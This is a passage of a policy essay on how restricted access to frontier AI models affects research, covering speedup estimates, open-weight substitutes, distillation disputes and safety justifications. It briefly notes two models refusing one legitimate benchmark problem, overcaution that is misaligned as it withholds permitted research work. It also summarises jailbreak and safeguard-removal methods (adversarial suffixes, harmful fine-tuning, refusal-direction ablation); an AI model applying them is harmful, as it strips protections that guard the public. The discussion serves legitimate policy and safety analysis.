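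Anthropic's position became less clear over the summer. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. In a private version, the company put its central estimate just below a doubling and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold in July.

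METR based its November estimate of a doubled pace mainly on an index of benchmark scores, which, according to Bot Mutiny, had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Reasonable changes to the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone multiplied the pace by roughly 1.7 to 1.8. This is higher than Anthropic's June finding suggests, but METR studied a later period and newer models.

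### What outsiders lose

These figures compare working with AI to working without it, but researchers who cannot use the newest model still have the previous one. The effect of a restriction is the difference between the two models, which may be much smaller.

Three sets of estimates allow a rough comparison for Mythos Preview. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that staff put their productivity gain at 2 times with Opus 4.6 and 4 times with Mythos. Kwa puts Anthropic's code output per person at 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 and 5.8 times in early 2026, when staff probably had Mythos Preview. *My picture of the present in AI*, published just before Anthropic announced Mythos, estimated that AI had sped up research engineering by a factor of 1.6, compared with Greenblatt's later estimate of 1.75. The last two columns of the table apply the two formulas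 above to these figures, assuming computing power stays the same.

| Basis of the estimate | Output with earlier models (no AI = 1) | Output with Mythos | Extra output from Mythos | Extra speed of research overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff's own reports | 2 | 4 | 100% | 46% |
| Amount of code, using Kwa's formula | 1.6 | 2.4 | 52% | 26% |
| Outside guesses about engineering | 1.6 | 1.75 | 9% | 5% |

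The estimates differ enough to support very different conclusions. A group that falls 5% behind will hardly notice, but one that falls 46% behind may lose most races to publish. The staff's figures are probably too high, for the reasons METR gives. The estimate in the lowest row may be too low, because Anthropic's staff may already have been using Mythos when the earlier estimate of 1.6 appeared.

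All three rows are about AI research at a company with plenty of computing power. A historian who uses a model to read old handwriting might gain much more from a better one, or nothing. The table also covers the weeks when outsiders had no Mythos-class model. Since June, most researchers have been able to use Fable, and the gap remains mainly for requests that its filters send to a weaker model.

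### The price of a six-month lag

Another way to estimate how much restricted access holds back research is to measure how quickly models improve at a particular part of it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments. Each model worked on eight AI research problems, such as selecting the best training data from a large pool. For each problem, it proposed an experiment and read a report of the results before proposing the next. A second model, the same in every test, wrote the code and ran the experiments so that differences in programming skill would not affect the comparison.

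Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, who worked under the same limits. They compared how much computing time the model and the best human attempt needed to reach the same score. If the human needed 20 hours and the model 10, the model was twice as efficient.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, averaging 2.3 times the efficiency of the best human attempts, although the uncertainty is large (1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, including the expert's pay. Access to such a model could therefore matter most to small university groups, which have few chips and cannot hire specialists.

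Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months. At that rate, researchers whose best model is six months old need about four times as much computing time to get the same result as those with access to the newest models.

That does not make the whole project four times as fast, because researchers also read, write, argue and wait for reviewers. If *s* is the share of the outsiders' time that goes on running experiments, and insiders do that part *f* times as fast, then:

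insiders' overall speed = 1 ÷ ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*f*)

Suppose a project takes outsiders 40 weeks, and experiments take 30% of that time, or 12 weeks. Insiders who run experiments four times as fast finish them in three weeks and the project in 31, so they are 1.29 times as fast overall. Even if their experiments took no time, the other work would still take 28 weeks, and they would be at most 1.43 times as fast.

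The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the doubling time is between 1.7 and 5 months, which gives an overall advantage of 1.38 to 1.20. If experiments took 60% of the time, a fourfold advantage would make insiders 1.82 times as fast. A nine-week delay, like the one between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, would make them only about 1.13 times as fast.

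A delay also sets outsiders back further when models improve quickly. Before December 2025, efficiency on TasteVal doubled only every 14 months. At that pace, a six-month lag would have given insiders an advantage of about 1.08. A company that keeps the same waiting period from year to year may therefore be putting outsiders at a growing disadvantage.

Outsiders can make up some of the difference by spending more. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, think longer between experiments, its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38 at 53% higher cost. The gain is equivalent to about six weeks of progress, though the estimate is uncertain enough that the true gain could be zero.

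The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly. The score a model reaches after all 40 hours has doubled about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. On this measure, a six-month lag puts outsiders behind by a factor of about 1.33. The lag may stop them from being first to an answer more often than it stops them from getting a good one.

TasteVal probably overstates what models can do in real research, because its problems have clear scores and give quick feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested roughly halved. TasteVal also does not test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving, a kind of judgement at which people are still better. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models chose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 chose the experts' preferred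 proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

The models in TasteVal rarely produced anything very original. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of their solutions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. Most of the efficient solutions combined known methods. The human experts' solutions contained no new components either. Lack of access to the best model may therefore slow researchers' improvements to existing methods more than it deprives them of original ideas, at least for now.

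The benchmark also provides a small example of a restriction affecting research. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight problems, so Jaffe and Sherburn scored them on the other seven. This made little difference to the averages, but a researcher working only on the refused problem would have needed another model.

### Discoveries made with unreleased models

Work inside the companies shows that their head start has some effect. By 23 September, METR (2026) had judged Mythos 5.2 a "substantial step above" Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. The public could not use a model of that generation until 9 November, so for nearly seven weeks Anthropic's researchers had a clearly better tool than their competitors at universities could buy.

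Insiders have also used unreleased models to make mathematical discoveries, such as the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December. Cryptographers elsewhere might have found these weaknesses with the same models, but nobody can tell how soon, because the companies also had skilled staff and large amounts of computing power. For the same reason, counting famous results from AI companies would not measure the effect of restricting access.

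These discoveries do not necessarily leave outside scientists worse off. Anyone can now build on OpenAI's published Yang–Mills proof or use the biology software that Anthropic's internal model made faster. If the companies had not used their models until they had shared them, these results might have arrived later. The loss is greater when a company withholds the result as well as the model, as with the cryptographic weaknesses, because other researchers may spend months looking for something that insiders already know.

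Companies also decide which problems to use their unreleased models on. A proof of a famous conjecture or a faster protein-design program is good publicity and may be useful to customers, while a study of plant diseases in one poor region offers a company much less. The Landsat study suggests that outsiders take up subjects like this once they have access, but nobody has compared the topics AI companies choose with those outside researchers would choose with the same models.

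### The missing measurement

No published study has measured how much restricted access to frontier models has slowed science, how many researchers it has driven away or which questions they have dropped. No one has systematically surveyed researchers who lost access to Fable or could never use Mythos. The closest evidence is still Bucknall and Trager's 12 interviews from 2023, in which seven researchers said access had helped determine which projects they pursued.

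Experiments that take AI away from people are hard to run. METR (2026) tried to repeat its earlier study of software developers, in which each developer did some tasks with AI and others without it. This time, many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who refused are probably the ones who benefit most from AI, so results from the remaining volunteers would understate its usefulness. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who took part. A study of researchers who lose their best model but keep a weaker one might have less trouble finding volunteers, since participants would not have to give up AI altogether.

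The shutdown of Fable 5 in June is a poor natural experiment. The model had been on sale for only three days, so hardly anyone had come to depend on it. All its users also lost access at once, so there is no similar group who kept access to compare them with.

Researchers could better measure the effect of restricted access by comparing fields that Fable's biology classifier covers, such as virology, with fields it mostly does not affect, such as ecology, before and after June 2026. They would have to allow for virologists who switched to another company's model. They would also have to wait, because much of the work begun that summer has not yet appeared in journals.

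Trusted-access programmes could provide still better evidence if they had more qualified applicants than places and chose among them by lottery. Any later difference between the winners and losers would then be due to access or chance. Comparing the biologists whom Anthropic admits with those it turns away, without a lottery, would repeat the problem that Sampat and Williams found with patents, because the admitted groups may have been stronger from the start. Researchers should record the projects that each research group starts and abandons as well as the papers it publishes, because a project abandoned for lack of access produces no paper.

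## Open-weight models as a substitute for restricted ones

A researcher who loses access to a closed model may still be able to finish the project with an open-weight one, which no company can switch off. The replacement has to be capable enough for the task if the researcher is using it as a tool. If the researcher is studying the model itself, the replacement has to share the property under study, and a weaker model may share it just as well as a stronger one.

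### Where an open model can stand in

In October 2026 Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Fable would have sent such requests to a weaker model, and a university would have needed Anthropic's Red Team tier to try them on Mythos. GLM-5.3 was strong enough to show that attackers can exploit the delay between a fix becoming public and reaching users, but testing it could not show how much faster Mythos would be.

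A model's average performance is a poor guide to whether it can do a particular job. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on a test of command-line work and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8. But when models had to find several facts hidden in a million tokens of text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 89% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro got 41%. A biologist who wants help with analysis scripts might therefore lose almost nothing by switching to an open model, while a historian searching a huge archive could miss most of the relevant passages.

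In research on models themselves, results from open models can carry over unevenly to closed ones, as a 2023 study by Andy Zou and colleagues shows. They searched for strings of characters that make a model comply with harmful requests when added to the prompt. The search needs gradients, so they ran it on open models such as Vicuna. The same strings worked on about 87% of requests to GPT-3.5, 47% of those to GPT-4 and 2% of those to Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suggested that GPT-3.5 was so vulnerable because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's outputs. Nobody could have known which closed models shared the weakness without testing them.

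Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples undid the safety training of both the open-weight Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, whose weights OpenAI has not released. For GPT-3.5, ten examples were enough, at a cost of less than 20 cents. Because two companies' models failed in the same way, the result is good evidence about safety training in general. This comparison was possible because OpenAI sold fine-tuning to outsiders, a service it is now winding down.

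An open model cannot replace a closed one when the claim is about a particular company's product. Suppose psychologists want to know how often ChatGPT encourages users' delusions in long conversations. The answer depends on OpenAI's training, hidden instructions and filters, and on what the app has stored about the user. An open model such as Kimi might encourage delusions more or less often, so testing it would not tell them how often ChatGPT does. They could still use Kimi to develop their test and check their scoring before paying to test ChatGPT.

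Open-weight models are a partial substitute in interpretability research. If researchers find that Llama registers a user's politics and adjusts its answers, they have shown that a language model can work this way. That gives them a reason to look for the same mechanism in Claude, but no evidence that Claude has it.

### The lag in 2026

Estimates of how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones in 2026 range from about three to ten months. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months, using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the leading model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

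Epoch's test for catching up was lenient, because an open model passed if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the resampled versions of the data. If Epoch had required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the older leader's, the lag would have been six months.

The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the choice of benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* uses 17 benchmarks and measures how long open models took to match each score a closed model had reached. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several scores in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 matched 4.3 months later. In 2026 the gap was four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions.

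Developers of open models may be training them, deliberately or not, to do well on the public questions. Testing could also explain part of the difference, because evaluators often run the models through other hosting companies to keep private questions away from Chinese developers, and those companies' setups may make the models perform slightly worse. A scientist's own problem is more like a private question than a public one, so the longer estimate is probably the better guide for research.

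The most recent figures, from 3 December, come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which compared scores on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The comparison covers only models the public could use, so the lag behind AI companies' internal models is longer.

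Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, make most of the leading open-weight models. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, were open-weight, and that seven of those eight were Chinese. A researcher who could use only American open models in early December would have been about six months behind instead of three. If AI research efficiency doubles every three months, as TasteVal suggests, the extra delay would nearly double the computing time needed for the same result.

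A model's origin can also affect the research. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe answers to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid such topics. A political scientist who uses a Chinese model to sort speeches about Taiwan should check a sample of the results by hand, even if the model does well on benchmarks.

### Open weights without open data

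Few of these models are fully open. Mozilla examined 16 notable releases and found that none included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires. Without that description, researchers cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or had seen the solution in training.

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI built Olmo for research on questions like that. The institute publishes the training data and code, along with a tool that matches a model's output to passages in the data. Researchers can also retrain a small version without some of the data and see what changes. This makes Olmo better than Kimi for studying how models learn, but it is much less capable as a research tool. The largest Olmo 3 model, released in November 2025, has 32 billion weights, while Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion. A Swiss public consortium has also released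 a model with its data and training code.

Nvidia's Nemotron models are an intermediate case. When Nvidia announced the Nemotron 3 family in December 2025, it promised to release the weights, the training software and recipes, and all the data it had the right to redistribute. Researchers should therefore be able to inspect much of the data, but not all of it. Nvidia released the largest model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, in early June 2026. Nathan Lambert of Interconnects cited the release as a sign that American open models were gaining strength, in the same post in which he criticised Fable's hidden safeguard.

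### What a large open model costs a university

Downloading the weights is free, but running them takes expensive hardware. Ergo uses only about 55 billion of its weights for each token, which saves computation, but all 1.1 trillion have to be in memory. At one byte per weight, they take up 1,100 gigabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, each with 288 gigabytes of memory, can hold them and leave room for the model's calculations.

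Renting one of these chips cost $7.19 an hour, down from $7.72 at the end of October, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At that price, the server costs about $58 an hour. An interpretability group would pay about $2,300 for 40 hours, which many grants could cover. Running the server all year would cost about $500,000.

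Fine-tuning all the weights is harder because standard methods need roughly 16 bytes of memory per weight, which would take at least eight such servers, at about $460 an hour. Most university groups would instead train a small set of extra weights or choose a smaller model. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the leader on Artificial Analysis' main index, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below.

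Researchers who need only a model's replies can pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a security test using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Hosting brings back some of the problems of a closed service, since the company may change its setup, but researchers can run the same weights on another host to see whether the result holds.

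Public infrastructure can cover some of these costs. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024. US-based researchers can apply for computing time, data and models contributed by federal agencies and companies. In 2025 the National Science Foundation, which leads the pilot, invited proposals for an operations centre to turn it into a lasting programme. Reviewers still vet applicants, but they do so to allocate scarce computing time, not to protect a product of their own.

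The National Deep Inference Fabric, led by Northeastern University with a $9 million grant from the National Science Foundation, runs large open-weight models on shared servers for interpretability research. A researcher submits a short program that specifies which activations to record or change, and the servers run the model with those changes and return only the requested numbers. Many people can therefore experiment on one copy of a large model, such as the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, without each renting a server. This resembles the remote white-box access that Casper and colleagues proposed, but it works only for models whose developers have released the weights.

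### The distillation dispute

The supply of strong open models depends partly on a dispute over how their developers train them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces examples for training another model to reason. Others asked Claude to grade answers, so that the grades could serve as rewards in training. Anthropic also says that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

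Anthropic accepts distillation as a legitimate method, which AI companies routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects that the companies it accuses of distilling Claude broke its terms and its ban on use in China, gained abilities for a fraction of what they cost to develop, and are unlikely to have kept Claude's safeguards. Defense One (2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a House committee that month.

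In April the White House took up the complaint. In a memo described in PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026), the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused entities based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The day before, a House committee had advanced a bill that would create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

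Chinese developers almost certainly train on American models' outputs. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that shows increasingly sophisticated ways of doing so. It is much less clear how much of the Chinese models' ability comes from this. Anthropic says a "significant part" but gives no measurement, and it attributed fewer than 1% of the exchanges to DeepSeek. The Business Times reports that Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5 partly because of better safeguards against distillation. This suggests distillation matters to Z.ai, although the claim comes from one unnamed person.

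Lambert thought Anthropic's account gave too few facts to be fully believable. He had little sympathy for a company that asks the government to act against developers who pay for ordinary answers, even if they break its terms. He suspected that the companies could stop the extraction of reasoning only by making their models less intelligent, and thought they should say so if that was true.

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports a broader objection from supporters of open models, who warn that treating distillation as theft of intellectual property could in practice restrict open-weight models, including independently developed ones. Outsiders usually cannot tell from a model's weights whether it was trained on Claude's outputs, and the web now contains so much AI-written text that a model can end up resembling another without anyone intending it. If hosting companies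 became liable for distilled models, they might drop any model whose developer could not prove where all its data came from. Proving this would be harder for a small university project than for a large company.

Measures against distillation already affect researchers who use closed models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes the limit on changing earlier messages in a Claude conversation as one of these measures. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on educational accounts and security research programmes, because people often used them to set up fraudulent accounts.

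### Losing the Chinese models

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". He argues that open-weight models are especially valuable to researchers, who can modify and study them more freely.

The US government has come close to acting against the developers. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a panel of officials approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. According to Zhou, the administration had still not listed any developer over distillation as of mid-October. A listing would not by itself stop researchers from downloading a model. Epoch, for example, used a model from Z.ai, which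 is already on the list, for the Firefox study. Sanctions under the House bill could go further, since a university's lawyers may well advise against any dealings with a sanctioned company.

Pressure for stronger action grew in November with a report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China. The committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later paid billions of dollars to replace. They also conclude that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on price and performance. Amazon's Ergo, released shortly afterwards, narrows the performance gap but does not close it.

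Chinese developers could also stop releasing open-weight models without an American ban. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July that Chinese officials had discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that computing power entirely.

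If Chinese models were banned, researchers could still use the copies they had already downloaded to replicate earlier work, but those copies would fall further behind newer models each month. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes mandatory safety testing for every model, regardless of origin. Researchers would keep access to the models that passed, although a demanding test could still be too expensive for a university that wanted to release its own.

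### The risk of releasing weights

The case against releasing the weights of the strongest models is that developers cannot recall them and users can remove the safeguards. If Anthropic discovers that people are misusing Fable, it can change the classifiers, close accounts or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly argues that governments' export controls can work only at certain points in the process.

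It takes little skill to make an open-weight model stop refusing harmful requests. Someone can fine-tune it on examples of compliance, as Qi and colleagues did. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found an even simpler method, which worked on 13 open chat models. They made a steering vector from a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, then altered the weights so that the model could no longer represent the difference between the two, and it mostly stopped refusing. The finding helped explain how refusal works, but it also gave attackers a method for removing it. The House committees estimate that stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model would take a few thousand dollars of computing. AISI often did not need to remove DeepSeek V4-Pro's safeguards, because the model refused only occasionally and repeating the request was enough.

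How dangerous an open-weight model is depends on what it can do. AISI found that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch estimated the gap at six to seven months. According to the House committees, an American AI developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Z.ai, but Epoch's Firefox study supports the general point.

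The committees also cite public reports that an attacker used a Chinese open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into several South Korean banks in September and October. The reports are evidence that criminals use open models in serious attacks, but they do not show whether the attacker could have succeeded with something else. That matters for judging whether restricting closed models achieves much.

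These dangers are much smaller for a model like Olmo, which is far too weak to match Mythos at writing attacks but is still useful for studying how models learn. Restricting only the most capable weights would therefore leave researchers many models to study. It would hinder security researchers and biologists more, because they need strong models in the fields where closed models' filters are strictest and open weights are most dangerous.

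## Whether safety and security justify the restrictions

Companies and governments defend restrictions on AI models by pointing to the harm that people could do with unrestricted ones. The argument for any particular restriction has five premises:

1. The model gives real help with a serious harm.
2. The restriction keeps that help from the people who would do the harm.
3. No less restrictive measure would do as well.
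4. The harm avoided outweighs the loss to research.
5. Outsiders can trust the judgement of whoever decides.

The argument works only if all five premises are true. If each is 80% likely, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. The premises also vary in strength between cyberattacks, biological weapons and faster AI development, so the argument may justify one of Fable's filters but not another.

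### Cyberattacks

The first premise is easiest to support in cybersecurity, because others can confirm that a software flaw exists. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 did far better than Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as writing exploits. Mythos 5 did only modestly better than Mythos Preview, but that model had already produced 181 working attacks on Firefox.

It is hard to keep attackers from using frontier models. Anthropic describes its cybersecurity safeguards as extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute got a single harmful request past them in a few hours and managed longer attacks after two days. Most criminals lack the institute's expertise, but a hostile intelligence service may not. Attackers can also use open-weight models. The institute estimated that these were four to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity, so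 a restriction gives defenders a head start of several months.

The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that governments and companies should use the time gained by restricting access to repair software, instead of continually tightening controls. Mythos finds flaws much faster than organisations can patch them, and the Trump administration has proposed cutting $700 million from the budget of the US cybersecurity agency. The essay accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. Repairs and access controls don't really conflict, since a filter on Fable takes no money from public agencies. But restrictions do little good if defenders don't use the extra time to fix their software.

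Less restrictive measures turned out to be possible. In April only organisations that Anthropic had chosen could use Mythos Preview, but since October individual researchers have been able to apply for the Defense tier. Anthropic could reply that it needed those months to build a vetting system. That is a reasonable defence of a temporary restriction, but it weakens the longer qualified researchers have to wait. University groups that study exploits still have no clear way to get access, so the loss to their research remains large.

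### Biological weapons

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain a known weapon and use it. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can substitute for the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic was not certain that Mythos 5 had crossed CB-1, but treated it as if it had. It judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

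Some of the evidence came from a harmless exercise in plant biology. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Three of the teams included specialists in plant disease, but two of the other three teams beat all of them on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken about 72 working days without AI.

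Six teams are too few to measure the effect precisely, and they produced plans rather than resistant plants. In a separate trial on chemical weapons, the model gave chemists moderate help, but their plans still depended on untested physics and faced problems of scale that the model could not solve. The evidence that AI gives real help is therefore weaker here than in cybersecurity, but the possible harm is much greater.

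An attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so a filter is only one of several barriers. Anthropic's filters have had a large gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's weapons classifiers did not run on its platforms for collecting human feedback, where about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and the gap closed before the release of Mythos 5, but the episode shows that a written policy may not cover everyone with access. The filter is also more likely to stop small groups than a determined and well-resourced state, which Anthropic thought would have a significant chance of getting at Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights.

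Anthropic could have launched Fable with a narrower filter if it had waited longer. It wrote in June that it had put robustness and coverage first in order to launch sooner, and by September its biology classifiers were flagging far fewer harmless questions. But a later launch would have left biologists with Opus for everything in the meantime, including the work that Fable's filters allowed.

Companies that make DNA could also screen their orders for dangerous sequences. This would put the burden on people who buy DNA instead of everyone who asks a model about biology. Screening alone cannot replace the filter, because a capable model might help a buyer get past it. Anthropic tests for this ability.

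Whether the harm avoided outweighs the loss depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose an engineered pandemic would kill ten million people, and a year of restriction lowers the chance of it by one in 100,000. The restriction then saves 100 lives on average. If it also delays a drug by six weeks, and that drug would save 1,000 lives a year, about 115 people die because of the delay, slightly more than the restriction saves. But if the restriction lowers the chance of the pandemic by one in 10,000, it saves 1,000 lives on average and is clearly worthwhile. People who agree about everything else can reach opposite conclusions because they make different guesses about a very small probability.

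### Anthropic's argument about faster AI development

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) contains the reasoning behind Fable's filter on frontier AI development. Anthropic argues that it could keep its own models safe and still increase the danger by helping other developers build powerful models sooner. Those models might pose similar risks "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards".

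Anthropic describes three ways this could happen. Other developers may train their models on Claude's answers. They may learn Anthropic's methods from leaks or by studying its models. And Anthropic's commercial success may attract investment to the industry and increase the supply of computing power.

Anthropic says it is unsure whether faster development is more dangerous overall. It could leave less time for researchers to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet very dangerous, for safeguards to improve, and for governments to respond. But it might preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. It might also mean that people build very advanced AI while training methods are still similar to today's, which Anthropic considers relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals, and before computing hardware becomes plentiful enough to make progress even faster.

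When Anthropic introduced the filter in June, it cited this part of the Risk Report and repeated that it was "uncertain about the severity of these risks". The filter blocks work such as using Claude to write training software, which is not one of the three routes in the February reasoning. That reasoning extends to customers who do this work, since they may also build a powerful model sooner. But the filter does not address the effect on investment, which selling Fable probably increases.

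All the premises are weaker for AI research than for cyberattacks. Fable does help with AI research, but the harm is indirect. An exploit can be used directly in an attack, whereas software for training models leads to disaster only if someone uses it to build a powerful model, the model lacks good safeguards, and it then causes harm or someone misuses it. Most people who ask for such software intend no harm.

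The filter also does little to slow Anthropic's largest rivals. OpenAI and Google have their own frontier models, so they lose at most whatever advantage Fable has over those models. Groups without a frontier model lose more, but they are less likely to build the next one.

Anthropic's spokesperson described to Quiroz-Gutierrez the aim of protecting the American and allied lead in advanced chips. The filter fits this aim better, because a foreign chipmaker may well lack equally good help elsewhere. But this is an argument about who should be ahead, and someone could accept it and still want American companies to develop AI as fast as possible.

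The vetted access that Lambert wanted for academics and non-profit researchers would be less restrictive. An identity check can separate a university from a company trying to copy Claude, but academics publish, so the company could still read the university's results. If a group used Fable to find a much cheaper way to train models, every developer could read about it, including careless ones. This is a real objection to vetted access for work on large training runs, but it is much weaker for a group that wants to test an unusual chip design or repeat a published experiment.

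### Howard's proposal to limit the leader first

Jeremy Howard objects that the company imposing the restriction is the one that should slow down. If the danger is that the frontier moves too fast, he argues, the obvious company to slow down is the leader, since everyone else is only catching up. He therefore wanted the leader to stop using its best model for frontier AI work while keeping that model open to everyone else.

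Anthropic's own use of AI makes the objection hard to dismiss. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* reports that by August the company had an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into Anthropic's production software. If better models speed up frontier research, Anthropic is one of the clearest examples of a company that benefits.

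Howard's rule would stop the frontier from advancing only until another company overtook the leader. The new leader would then have to stop using its own best model, and a third company could overtake it. Progress might be slower than it is now, because each leader would lose its best tool, or faster, because many more groups would have the world's best model.

Anthropic could also reply that it cares who builds powerful models as well as how soon they are built. Under Howard's rule, frontier work would pass to companies whose safeguards might be worse. This reply works only if Anthropic's safeguards are better than its rivals', and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of that.

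Neither reply answers a weaker version of the objection, which is that a company restricting other people's research because it fears acceleration should accept a comparable limit on its own research. Until November 2026, Anthropic had not announced such a limit.

### Commercial motives

Other critics suspect that the filter mainly protects Anthropic's lead, and Dean Ball thought the hidden safeguard had strengthened that suspicion. Lambert said that a company's ability to treat its users so badly and still lead the market was a sign of concentrated power. He believes that Anthropic trusts only itself to oversee the most advanced AI research.

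Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the secrecy in June but defended the restriction itself. In his view, Anthropic may legitimately refuse to help competitors build models, whether for commercial reasons, safety reasons or both.

A commercial motive does not make the safety argument wrong. A drug company that reports a danger in a rival's product may be right, even though it profits from the report. But the harm avoided has to be harm to the public, so Anthropic's profit cannot count toward it. Because Anthropic gains from its own decision to restrict access, outsiders have good reason to ask for independent evidence.

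A company's motives are easiest to judge when safety and profit favour different decisions. The filter on frontier development is a poor test because both favour it. The biology filter is a better test, because Anthropic loses business when it sends paying biologists to a weaker model. A programme for AI researchers at universities would also be a good test, because most of them don't compete with Anthropic for customers. If Anthropic admitted none of them, the decision would be hard to explain commercially, unless the company feared that their published work would help its rivals.

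### What outside research contributes to safety

Restrictions can also make AI more dangerous by hindering the people who find its faults. Lambert argues that science depends on many independent people testing one another's ideas, so it cannot advance inside a single company. Outsiders found several of the faults described earlier, including the attack strings (Andy Zou and colleagues) and the fine-tuning weakness (Xiangyu Qi and colleagues).

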